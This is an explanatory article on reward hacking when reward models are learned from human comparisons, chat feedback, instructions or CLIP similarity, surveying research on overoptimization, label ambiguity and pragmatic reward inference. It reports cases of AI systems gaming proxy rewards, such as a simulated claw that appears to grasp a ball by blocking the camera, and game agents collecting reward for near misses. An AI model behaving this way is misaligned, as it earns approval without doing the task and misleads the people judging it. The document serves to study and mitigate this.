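# Reward hacking when reward models are learned from noisy or ambiguous human language

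## How human language is turned into a reward, and how that reward gets exploited

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error: the system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts to make higher rewards more likely. A programmer can write the reward for chess in one line, because a program can check who won, but nobody can do that for "a helpful answer to a worried patient". Developers instead ask people to judge the system's attempts, then fit a second program to those judgements to supply the reward. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) counts it among the most influential ways of fitting language models to human preferences. Its best-known failure is reward hacking, in which a system earns high scores without doing what people wanted.

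The system being trained is the policy, a rule that maps a situation or prompt to an action or answer. The reward model is a learned function that gives each action or answer a numerical score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained the two in a loop. Contractors watched pairs of clips of a simulated robot or game player, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. The reward model learned to predict their choices, and the policy trained on its scores while the contractors judged new clips. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that teaching a simulated backflip took about 900 comparisons, which was less than an hour of one person's time, and some 70 hours of simulated practice. Across the experiments, people judged under 1% of what the policy did, so most of the scores that shaped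 it were for behaviour no person had looked at.

Comparisons are only one way to tell a machine what you want. A teacher can comment on what a robot just did. A user can give an instruction, which a program then matches against the machine's behaviour, or press a thumbs-up button under a reply. An organisation can write rules, or a list of weighted criteria called a rubric, for a language model to grade by. Rubric grading and automatic checks for correct answers now supply much of the reward for language models. However, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) still uses comparison-based reward models for open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answer.

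Each form of feedback loses some information. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which comparisons mislead. One kind of action is always worth 1 to the judge. Another is worth 10, but the judge notices this only 40% of the time and otherwise rates it 0. The judge therefore picks the worse action in 60% of comparisons, and the data don't include the size of the missed benefit. A sentence of explanation could include it, but sentences are hard to turn into a number because they are imprecise and people from different cultures use the same words differently.

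### From choices to scores

Most reward models fitted to comparisons rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score r and ties the gap between two scores to the chance that a person prefers one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the scores are equal, the formula predicts that people will choose A half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, they choose A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. If three out of four raters chose A, and no other data affect the scores, the gap settles at the natural logarithm of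 3, about 1.1. Adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction, because the formula uses only the gaps between scores.

Under the formula, a rater facing a gap of 10 would make the contrary choice only about once in 22,000 comparisons, so a single careless mistake would count as very strong evidence that the gap is smaller. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which keeps the probability of a contrary choice from falling below 5%.

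### Pushing the score up

Once the reward model exists, training can raise its score in several ways. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, a little at a time, towards answers that score well. Left alone, this tends to go wrong: Casper and colleagues note that language models trained without a restraint often learn to produce nonsensical text. The usual restraint is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Training then maximises

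average reward − τ × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

where τ sets the price of moving. The divergence is zero for an unchanged policy and grows as the policy comes to favour answers it would once hardly ever have given. Liu and colleagues give the exact solution: each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(reward/τ). A rare answer can still take over, then, if its score is high enough and τ low enough.

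Best-of-n sampling does not change the policy. It draws n answers to the same prompt and returns the one the reward model scores highest. This also moves the output distribution away from the policy's, by a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 for a thousand answers and 10 for sixty thousand. Researchers like it because they can optimize harder against a reward model by raising n.

### When the score and the wish come apart

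Training optimises a proxy reward. The true reward is what the people giving feedback wanted, which nobody observes directly. Reward misspecification is any mismatch between the two. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward by exploiting that mismatch, either without serving the true reward or at its expense.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, illustrate this with a cleaning robot. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each, but the proxy rewards only a clean attic. A robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic raises its proxy reward from 0 to 1, while the true reward drops from 2 to 1. They define a proxy as hackable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. They prove that when all policies are considered, including those that act at random,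 a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. They concede that this standard is strict, because there may be a bad pair of policies that no actual training run would find. Still, the result means that proxies are normally flawed, and the practical question is how far training can go before it reaches the flaw.

The best-known case with a learned reward comes from the 2017 experiments. A simulated robot claw was supposed to grasp a ball, and the judges watched it through a single camera. The policy learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The judges approved, the reward model learned to reward that view, and the policy kept producing it. The reward model predicted the judges' approval correctly, but the judges had approved failed grasps because flat video carries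 too little information about depth. Watching the same clip more closely would have helped little. OpenAI fixed the feedback by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which let the judges estimate depth.

Often the proxy reward and the true reward rise together at first, and then the proxy keeps rising while the true reward falls. This later stage is called overoptimization. To measure it, researchers need a true reward they can check at every step, and collecting thousands of human judgements per step would cost too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, then optimised against a proxy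 and scored the results with the gold model.

The gold score rose and then fell, along a regular curve. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, best-of-n sampling gave

gold score = d(α − βd)

where α stands for the early gains and β for the speed at which the proxy's flaws eat them up. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at zero at twice that distance. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Proxies that had seen fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The KL penalty disappointed: under reinforcement learning it worked like stopping early, and gave no better gold score at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

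Their analysis also shows that if the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of true reward on average. Such noise therefore can't explain a fall in true reward. The most likely cause of a fall is that optimisation reaches answers unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

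Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that relationship held exactly, increasing the data five hundredfold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, would make the gain only 1.4 times as large. They also drew labels at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, which reversed 33.6% of them, and found the same pattern with a slightly looser fit.

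That result is reassuring mainly about random labelling errors. In a gold-model experiment, one scoring function produces every label, so labels can be wrong, but never because the question was ambiguous. The setup could not have produced the claw example, because it leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what they intend. Gao and colleagues name this omission as their main limitation.

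### Three things called noise

Engineers tend to call disagreement between raters noise, and sometimes it is. Label noise, in the strict sense, is feedback that differs from what the person would have said on careful reflection. Raters get tired, and those paid by the item have a reason to hurry. More data averages out the resulting errors if they fall evenly on both sides, but they may not. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets of human ratings and removed the raters who contradicted themselves most. The majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that some of those raters may have had no opinion and answered because the form required it.

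Ambiguous wording, by contrast, supports two or more reasonable readings. When asked which reply is more "helpful", one person looks for information, another for emotional support, and a third for something to act on. Each may answer consistently, so asking them again a month later would not reveal the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the question needs to be reworded in such cases, and that averaging the answers only hides the ambiguity.

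People can also understand a question the same way but want different things. Two raters may agree that "good advice" about lending money to a brother means advice one would be glad to have followed, yet prefer different answers because one puts family first and the other savings. Rewording the question won't resolve this disagreement. Someone has to decide whether to serve each rater separately or choose between them, and training a single reward model settles this implicitly, usually in favour of the majority.

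Published methods do not always distinguish these cases. For example, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats logical inconsistency in the labels as error, and uses "disagreement" only for variation that does not change which of the two answers ranks higher. This largely fails to account for raters who reverse the order because they read the question differently.

Votes alone don't show why raters disagree. If 60% of raters choose A and 40% choose B, the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a reward about 0.4 higher than B's. The gap would be the same if everyone slightly preferred A and chose erratically, if the wording had split raters into two camps with firm views, or if they held opposed values. Casper and colleagues cite a proof that a mixture of reward functions cannot be recovered from two-way choices without further context.

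### Uncertainty that data removes, and uncertainty that stays

A reward model can be uncertain because it has too few ratings or because people disagree. If 100 raters split evenly between two answers, the share of the wider population that prefers either one could plausibly lie anywhere from 40% to 60%. With 10,000 raters, the range shrinks to between 49% and 51%. Statisticians call the uncertainty that shrinks with more raters epistemic. They call the even split itself aleatoric, because it remains however many people one asks. An ordinary reward model gives a single score that captures neither kind, and *RewardUQ* (2026) points out that such a score overlooks the uncertainty that comes from limited feedback. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) estimates the two separately, using the spread among several trained networks as a sign of missing data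 and the spread among human ratings as a sign of an unclear objective.

Whether uncertainty is aleatoric (irreducible) or epistemic (reducible) depends on what the model can see, as *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) explains in general terms. A rater's reading of "helpful" shapes their feedback, but the reward model never receives that reading. If the dataset recorded it, an even split among raters might turn into two groups with predictable choices. The model would then need more data to learn both patterns, so the once irreducible uncertainty would have become reducible. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) likewise observes that people often call variation in human responses irreducible when clearer annotator guidelines would reduce it.

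Collecting more of the same data does not always fill a gap in the data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) describes uncertainty that remains no matter how many samples are drawn from the usual source, but that a single sample from a different source can remove.

### "Keep the answer short and complete"

In an invented example, a company tells its raters to reward answers that follow the instruction "keep the answer short and complete". A user asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet. The hurried reader thinks the instruction means to answer the question in as few words as possible, while the thorough reader thinks it means to include every step without padding.

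The training comparisons contain only ordinary answers, some brief and some full. Hurried raters chose the answers with fewer words, and thorough raters chose the ones that mentioned more steps. The reward model learns to give points for both features and averages the points. All scores below are out of 10.

| Answer | Worth to the hurried reader | Worth to the thorough reader | Points for brevity | Points for steps mentioned | Proxy reward |
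|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence: blot, then dab with cold water and mild soap | 9 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Full guide in two paragraphs | 3 | 9 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Keyword list: "Blot. Water. Soap. Vinegar. Rinse. Dry." | 2 | 2 | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |

An optimiser picks the keyword list, which both readers rank last. A fair average of the answers' actual value would have favoured the single sentence (6.5, against 6 for the guide and 2 for the list), which serves the thorough reader poorly. Ambiguity explains part of the problem, because it leads to rewards for two separate features. Underspecification explains the rest, because the comparisons didn't show whether raters valued a mention of each step or an explanation of it, which occur together in ordinary answers.

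How soon the list appears depends on how strongly the policy is optimized for reward. Suppose the starting policy writes the list once in 10,000 attempts and otherwise splits evenly between the sentence and the guide. Best-of-10 sampling will return the list for about one in a thousand prompts, and best-of-30,000 for about 95% of them. Under a KL penalty with τ = 1, the list's probability is 0.3%. Lowering τ to 0.25 raises it to 99%.

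Adding ten thousand more comparisons between sentences and guides would not change any of this. A few comparisons of a keyword list with either one would teach the reward model to score the list lower. The sentence and the guide would still be tied at 6, because that tie comes from the instruction.

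## Inferring a reward from what a teacher says

A teacher who comments freely can convey more than a rater who picks one of two answers, but the system has to convert the comment into a score for every action it might take, including actions the teacher never mentioned. One method measures how closely an image of the result matches the comment. Another infers which reward function would have led a person to say those words. The inferred function is a proxy reward, so a mistake about the speaker becomes an error that a policy can exploit.

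### Chat messages as evidence

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) let people teach in their own words. They had 104 pairs play a game in which the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the teacher could see the values. Colour determined whether an object gained or lost points, and shape determined how many. The values differed between teachers, so one might want pink squares and another yellow triangles. Each pair played ten levels, and after each one the teacher typed messages to the learner in a chat window.

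In 63% of rounds the teacher judged what the learner had just done, with messages such as "Not a good move". In 34% the teacher described what things were worth ("I think Yellow is bad"), and in 6% the teacher said what the learner should have done ("Top left would have been better"). Teachers tended to start with descriptions and switch to praise as the learner improved.

To learn from a message, the method splits it into a sentiment and a target:

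sentiment = f · w + noise

Here w holds the unknown worth of each kind of object, and f lists the kinds the message is about. A standard program scores the message's sentiment from its wording. For a description, f contains the objects named, so "I think Yellow is bad", with a sentiment of −16, lowers the estimated worth of yellow objects. For "good job", f contains everything the learner has just collected. If the learner picked up four pink squares and a blue circle, the estimated worth of blue circles also rises somewhat, and this mistake remains until a later message corrects it.

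Sumers and colleagues built three artificial learners. The literal learner used only this formula. The "pragmatic" learner also took into account what speakers convey beyond the literal meaning of their words, as when "some of the apples are red" usually implies that others are not. It treated a message that only named objects, such as "pink circles", as praise, and it lowered the estimated worth of everything a message left out. The third learner was a small neural network, trained on 388 recorded rounds to predict the worth of each kind of object from the words and the learner's actions.

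When taught by 148 new people, the literal learner earned 34.7% of the highest possible score, the network 35.0% and the pragmatic learner 42.8%. Human learners had earned 44.3%, helped somewhat by seeing their own scores. The network mishandled negative descriptions, which were rare in its training data.

Reading silence as disapproval therefore helped in this game, but that depends on the teacher. Teachers here had every reason to mention what mattered most. If a teacher forgot about blue squares, the pragmatic learner would still lower its estimate of their value. Errors in the estimates could also do little harm, because a learner could choose among only 124 combinations of objects on each level.

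### Words for today and words for later

Suppose a customer tells a booking assistant "I'd like the JetBlue flight". The customer may have a lasting preference for JetBlue. Or the airline's name may just be the quickest way to point at a flight that suits them for other reasons. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, assume that speakers choose their words with both purposes in mind. Their listener applies Bayes' rule, which says how to update a belief on new evidence:

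P(reward | words, options) ∝ P(words | reward, options) × P(reward)

The first factor on the right is a model of the speaker:

P(words | reward, options) = α × P_action(words | reward, options) + (1 − α) × P_describe(words | reward)

P_action is the chance of hearing those words from someone who only wants the right flight out of the ones on screen. To compute it, the model multiplies, for each flight, the chance that the speaker wants it by the chance that the words would pick it out. P_describe is the chance of hearing the words from someone describing their general tastes, whatever is on screen. Lin and colleagues call α the speaker's "nearsightedness" and set it to 0.5.

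They tested this on a game in which one crowdworker played a customer and another an assistant. The customer received eight secret preferences about things such as airline, price and number of stops. In each round the pair saw three flights, and the assistant could book one or ask for guidance. A correct booking earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100 and a request for help lost 20, so customers had a reason to say things that would still be useful in later rounds. The pairs produced 2,568 messages over 813 games.

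Lin and colleagues tested each inferred reward on 1,000 random sets of three flights. The full model chose the flight that best matched the customer's true preferences 59.1% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The rate was 57.8% for a version that treated every message as a description of tastes and 52.8% for one that treated every message as pointing to a flight. A model given exact values for three of the eight preferences and no information about the other five would score 60.2%.

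The inferred reward was therefore wrong about two times in five, even though the 91 games set aside for testing were the ones where the human players had done best. Some of the errors come from ambiguous wording. Lin and colleagues give the example of a user who likes "the cheap jetblue flight" and may or may not care about JetBlue. But a model that always picked the better of the two readings would still have reached only 62.9%. Customers also left many preferences unstated, and the component that matched messages to flights chose the right flight only 74% of the time.

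### Reading too much into an instruction

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, replace nearsightedness with a horizon, H: the number of choices that the speaker expects the listener to make on the strength of one remark. Their speaker is a guide advising someone who gathers mushrooms. The guide can see the first patch but not the later ones, and values a remark at

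U = value in this patch + (H − 1) × average value in other patches

The guide then chooses each possible remark with probability proportional to e^(βU), so a guide with a higher β more reliably chooses the best remark. In simulations, guides with a short horizon mostly gave instructions, such as to take the spotted red mushroom, while those with a longer horizon described what made mushrooms good or bad.

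A literal listener follows an instruction if the named mushroom is there and otherwise picks at random. A pragmatic listener infers the reward from the guide's remark, so it needs to know the guide's horizon, H. When the guide was thinking only of the visible patch and the pragmatic listener assumed a longer horizon, it overgeneralised and did worse than the literal listener.

An invented example shows how. A patch holds a red spotted mushroom and a plain brown one, and the guide says "take the spotted one". Two rewards are equally likely beforehand:

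- Spots are good: spots add 1 point and colour makes no difference.
- Red is good: red adds 4 points and spots take away 3.

Whether spots or red is good, the red spotted mushroom is worth 1 and the plain brown one is worth 0, so the instruction is sound. The next patch has only a spotted brown mushroom, which is worth 1 if spots are good and −3 if red is good. The gatherer can also leave it and get 0.

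The guide could equally have said "take the red one". A guide thinking only of this patch has no reason to prefer either phrase, so the word "spotted" is no evidence about the reward. A guide thinking one patch ahead expects the gatherer to follow the same word there too. If spots are good, saying "spotted" brings 1 point more than saying "red", and with β = 1 the guide says it 73% of the time. If red is good, it brings 3 points less, and the guide says it 5% of the time. Hearing "spotted" from such a guide raises the chance that spots are good from 50% to 0.731 / (0.731 + 0.047), or 94%.

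| What the gatherer assumes about the guide | Chance that spots are good | Expected value of taking the spotted brown mushroom | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking of this patch only | 50% | −1 | Leave it |
| Thinking one patch ahead | 94% | +0.76 | Take it |
| Equally likely to be doing either | 69% | −0.23 | Leave it |

If the guide was thinking only of this patch, the gatherer who takes the brown mushroom loses a point on average. A gatherer who followed the instruction without inferring anything from it would have left the mushroom alone and lost no points.

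The table's last row is the remedy that Sumers and colleagues propose. The listener gives each horizon a probability, works out what the remark would imply under each one, and adds up the results:

P(reward | words) ∝ P(reward) × Σ_H P(words | reward, H) × P(H)

However, the unsure gatherer makes more cautious inferences. If the guide was thinking ahead, the gatherer misses an average gain of 0.76 points by not taking the brown mushroom.

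Pragmatic listeners did better in a follow-up experiment with people. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, asked 99 participants to advise tourists about to visit one, two or four mushroom patches. The participants chose their 2,772 messages from menus, so the listeners never had to work out what a word meant. The results below are the average value of the mushrooms that a listener would pick in other patches, where the maximum is 1.75.

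| Listener | Average value |
|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 |
| Assumes a horizon of one patch | 0.83 |
| Assumes a horizon of four patches | 0.91 |
| Knows the number of patches | 0.93 |
| Infers the horizon from the message | 0.94 |

Even a fixed and often wrong assumption beat literal listening on average, though an average over all three trip lengths can hide losses with the most short-sighted guides. Not knowing the horizon in advance did little harm. When the listeners then learned by trial and error, the one that inferred the horizon fell 9.55 points short of perfect choices over 25 picks, compared with 9.42 for the one that knew it and 12.14 for a learner with no advice. Participants were also more honest than the model predicted. A speaker who cares only about steering the listener would exaggerate how good spots are, but people regularly chose the true value.

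Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, had reached a more pessimistic conclusion about demonstrations. In one of their examples, a robot watches a person walk along a pavement and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. A robot that assumes the person is teaching it concludes that grass is forbidden, since a teacher would have stepped on it to show that it was allowed. That conclusion is too strong if the person was merely walking home. Milli and Dragan prove that wrongly assuming someone is teaching always does at least as badly as wrongly assuming they are not, provided that a literal robot, which assumes the person isn't teaching, does at least as well with someone who is teaching as with someone who isn't. In data from 60 people, the literal robot did at least as well as the robot that assumed teaching, even when the people were trying to teach, partly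 because many of them did not teach in the way the model predicted.

The two sets of results are compatible. A literal robot already learns a good deal from a demonstration, whereas a literal listener learns nothing about other mushrooms from "take the spotted red one", so almost any inference is an improvement. Consistent with this, the gains in the mushroom experiment came mainly from instructions. Milli and Dragan also warn that a model can predict people's behaviour better and still be worse at working out what they want, and this applies to both settings.

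Newer systems use a language model to determine how broadly a correction applies. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a user tells a robot not to spill coffee on a laptop. The language model adds distance from the laptop to the list of things the reward can depend on, then determines whether to widen that item to cover all electronics. Reading a correction too narrowly can also hurt performance. An older method that could only add items scored 1.00, the best possible behaviour, in a simulated task where adding was enough, but 0.59 in one that required widening.

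### Treating a stated reward as a clue

The idea of reading a reward in the light of what its author was thinking about comes from Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*. Their speaker is an engineer who writes down a reward function with certain surroundings in mind. An ordinary robot maximises that function wherever it goes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat it as evidence about the true reward, on the assumption that engineers tend to write rewards that work well in the places they had in mind:

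P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × V)

V is the true reward a robot would earn in the training environment by following the written reward. From this, Bayes' rule gives a probability for each candidate true reward.

In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The training maps contain no lava, and the engineer forgets about it. Any penalty for lava, or none at all, would have produced the same behaviour on those maps, so the robot can't tell from the written reward which one the engineer would have wanted. It samples several candidate rewards and picks the route whose worst score across the sample is highest. Because some candidates penalise lava heavily, the robot goes around it.

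The same rule would leave the spotted brown mushroom alone even with a 94% chance that spots are good, because a loss of 3 remains possible. Other designs are less cautious. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes an assistant that also considers several possible goals but chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across them. This assistant was more accurate and more helpful than one that followed ambiguous instructions literally. A related option for chatbot developers is to lower a score where the reward model is uncertain.

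Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested reward hacking directly. They gave the robot two sensors that agreed on all terrain types during training. In the test, one sensor read some squares as the target while the other read them as grass. A robot that took the written reward literally could head for these squares if they were closer, while the cautious robot went to the target that both sensors identified. The keyword list about wine stains exploits the same kind of gap, between mentioning a step and explaining it. A learner that considered both readings possible would have had reason to distrust the list's high score.

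The cautious robot entered lava less often in every version of the simulation, though its advantage shrank when the reward depended on a program that sorted terrain into known types. That program had no category for lava and sometimes labelled it as the target.

Worst-case planning steers the robot away from anything unfamiliar, even a giant pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note. It also depends on the zero point of each candidate reward. Adding a constant to a reward doesn't change which route is best, but it can change which candidate looks worst, so the designers have to choose a common reference point. And if no candidate resembles the true reward, planning for the worst candidate offers little protection. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the engineer follow-up questions would matter more in the end.

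### Completing "Stay away"

A person's behaviour may supply what their instruction leaves out. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) combines instructions with demonstrations for a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee past a table, a laptop and a person. IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. A single demonstration fits many rewards. For example, a path that curves around the laptop may also pass close to the person, and the robot can't tell which one the demonstrator cared about. The instruction "Stay away" narrows the possibilities but doesn't specify what to avoid.

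Their method first gives GPT-5 the instruction, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points. The language model then infers a command that would explain why the paths differ. For example, if the demonstrator kept the mug unusually far from the table, the model completes "Stay away" as "Stay away from the table". If several completions fit, it can return more than one.

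A second language model, GPT-4o, then goes through the 19 numbers that describe the scene, such as the position of the laptop and the tilt of the mug, and marks the ones that matter for the completed command. This list of marks is the mask. Training adds a penalty based on it:

total loss = mismatch with the demonstrations + λ × change in reward when irrelevant numbers change

To compute the second term, the program adds random noise to each number marked irrelevant and measures how much the reward changes. This trains the reward model to ignore those numbers, though it still receives them as input. Hwang and colleagues compared this with a stricter version that sets them all to zero.

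In tests with deliberately vague commands, the completions included the right one 76.4% of the time. Completing the command also improved the masks. Of the numbers GPT-4o marked as relevant, 53% were correct when it saw only the vague command, compared with 71% when it saw the completed command and 79% when it saw a fully clear one. On preferences that the reward model had not trained on, the full method picked the better of two paths 21.4% more often than an earlier method that fed the vague command into the reward model. In a separate test with clear commands, the earlier method needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well.

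The result for vague commands somewhat overstates performance, because Hwang and colleagues ran the completion step five times and trained the reward models on the most accurate run. They also tested only six preferences, each about a single object, so the language model never had to work out two preferences at once.

A wrong completion can train the reward to ignore what the person cared about. Suppose the person meant the laptop and the language model wrote "table". The mask then marks the laptop's position as irrelevant, and training penalises the reward for responding to it. The resulting reward gives the robot no incentive to keep coffee away from the laptop, except where avoiding the table has that effect. One of the worked examples in the prompt makes this mistake easy. It interprets a path high above both the table and the laptop as "Stay away from the table", on the grounds that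 people avoid a flat laptop by going around it. The model would therefore misread anyone who lifts the mug high to protect the laptop.

The harm from a wrong mask depends partly on how the mask is applied. When Hwang and colleagues set the masked numbers to zero, the reward model could not recover from a wrong mask. This version did poorly with masks from the language model, especially as demonstrations accumulated. With the penalty, demonstrations that consistently avoid the laptop can still move the reward towards the correct one, but mask errors still worsened the results. On a real robot arm, the gap between the path chosen using the learned reward and the best available path was 59.4% smaller than under the earlier method when the masks were perfect, and 44.8% smaller when they came from the language model. The penalty also doesn't correct the completed sentence, which the reward model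 still treats as what the person said.

Alternatively, the robot can ask the person for guidance. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot checks how much each feature varied across a person's demonstrations. If the mug stayed upright every time but its distance from the laptop varied widely, the person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy keeping the mug level to think about it. The robot tells the person that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop and requests new demonstrations with that in mind. In simulation and in a study with a real arm, the robot recovered the person's reward better with these requests than with random questions or further unguided demonstrations. However, it can only ask about features already on its list, and a language model chooses which of those to ask about.

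## Rewarding an agent for matching a written instruction

Inferring what a teacher meant requires a model of the teacher. A simpler approach does without one and rewards behaviour for matching a written instruction. The designer writes an instruction such as "climb down the middle ladder", and a program scores how closely the agent (the game character or robot that the policy controls) seems to have followed it. That score is a proxy reward, and it can contain false positive rewards, which are rewards for behaviour that does not satisfy the instruction.

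Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, measured how much harm such errors do. Their reward came from CLIP, a vision-language model that learned from images paired with text. CLIP turns an image or a sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and related images and sentences get similar lists. The reward is the cosine similarity of two embeddings:

similarity = E(behaviour) · E(instruction) / (|E(behaviour)| × |E(instruction)|)

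The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides out their lengths, so only their direction affects the score, and a perfect match scores 1.

Suppose an embedding has three entries, for "taking", "pill" and "colour" (real embeddings have hundreds). The instruction "take the red pill" becomes (1, 1, 0.3), and a video of someone taking the blue pill becomes (1, 1, −0.3). Their cosine similarity is 1.91/2.09, or about 0.91. An agent rewarded for this similarity would score highly for taking the wrong pill, because colour has little effect on the score.

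Huang and colleagues tried this reward in three games where the ordinary reward is rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, the player climbs, jumps and collects keys to get from room to room. In a Minigrid task, the player touches a series of objects in a set order. Crafter is a two-dimensional version of Minecraft with hunger, thirst and monsters. A written walkthrough divided each task into steps, 97 of them for Montezuma's Revenge, and the reward model scored the agent on one step at a time. Once the agent had earned 2 points on a step, the program moved to the next, so an agent could get past a step by collecting enough reward for near misses.

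### Similar words, different outcomes

Huang and colleagues describe two faults in the similarity score. The first is state entanglement, where behaviour scores well because its description shares words with the instruction, even though it leads to a different outcome, as with the two pills. The second is composition insensitivity, where the score can stay high when steps are missing or out of order. An agent told to "pick up a tool, then fix a machine" can score well for just picking up the tool, and one told to "turn off the machinery, then perform maintenance" can score well for doing the maintenance first. Partly met criteria cause similar problems when a language model grades answers against a rubric.

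To test whether a reward model could detect mismatches between gameplay and instructions, researchers took recordings that matched an instruction and altered either the recording or the instruction. They negated the instruction ("do not do" the step) or ran the video backwards. They also joined two recordings and their two instructions, then swapped the order or cut out half on one side only. The reward model should have given all the altered pairs low scores, but it gave them high scores in all three games tested, even though its training data had included similar altered pairs as examples of mismatches.

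They then trained agents on two versions of the reward. Pixl2R used only the latest frame, while ELLM- was based on how the scene had changed over a stretch of play. They compared these agents with one given a curiosity bonus, which rewards reaching unfamiliar situations and ignores the instructions. Averaged over the three games, agents scored 49% lower with Pixl2R and 41% lower with ELLM- than the curiosity agent. The gap was only 14% for ELLM- in Montezuma's Revenge but 78% for Pixl2R in Minigrid. An agent with no added reward scored 28% lower than the curiosity agent, so on average the instruction rewards led to worse scores than adding no reward.

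A map of where agents collected reward in Montezuma's Revenge helps explain this. The agents received reward across large parts of the room, even for falling off cliffs. Many learned easy actions, such as moving in roughly the right direction, but never learned the well-timed jumps the walkthrough called for.

The reward models had looked accurate beforehand, when about 98% of the matches they accepted on recorded test data from Crafter were correct. But the recordings came from expert play, and an agent in training does many things that experts never do. The gold-model experiments also pointed to this kind of difference between the test data and the agent's behavior as the cause of overoptimization.

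### Why a false reward does more harm than a missing one

A reward model can also give a false negative, failing to reward an agent that followed the instruction. Huang and colleagues compared false negatives with false positives by deliberately adding errors to a reward based on the agent's true position in the game. In one version they deleted some of the correct rewards. In the other they kept every correct reward and added a one-off reward of 0.1 at wrong places on the map. As they increased the share of errors, false positives reduced performance more than false negatives did.

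A second experiment used three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. All the agents in the table below also had a curiosity bonus. The last column shows total reward over all of training, so it is higher for agents that learn faster.

| Added instruction reward | Reached the exit | Reward over training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.55 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0.61 |
| Also gives a little for coming near each target | 73% | 0.18 |
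| Rewards steps in any order | 17% | 0.05 |

The agents in the last row kept earning reward for the final instruction, "walk left to the door", by returning to the door without the key that opens it. They would have earned more by completing every step, so the best policy under this faulty reward was still the right one, but training got stuck before finding it.

Huang and colleagues treat the first row as the extreme case of false negatives, since an agent without an instruction reward misses every correct reward. Losing those rewards did little harm there, but only because the curiosity bonus kept the agent exploring. Without the bonus, an agent with no instruction reward never reached the exit, while one with the perfect instruction reward always did.

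Their theoretical argument treats the instruction reward as an estimate of how much reward still lies ahead. An earlier theorem limits how much a wrong estimate can cost. Leaving out the weights that make later steps count less, the limit is

cost ≤ c × (underestimates along the best route + overestimates along the agent's own route)

where c depends on how heavily training relies on the estimate. False negatives add to the first sum. That sum can't grow without end, because the estimate never drops below zero, and an estimate of zero everywhere is the same as having no guidance. False positives add to the second sum, which follows the route the agent takes. An agent that finds an overestimated spot tends to go back there and may find more of them nearby, so the errors can feed on themselves.

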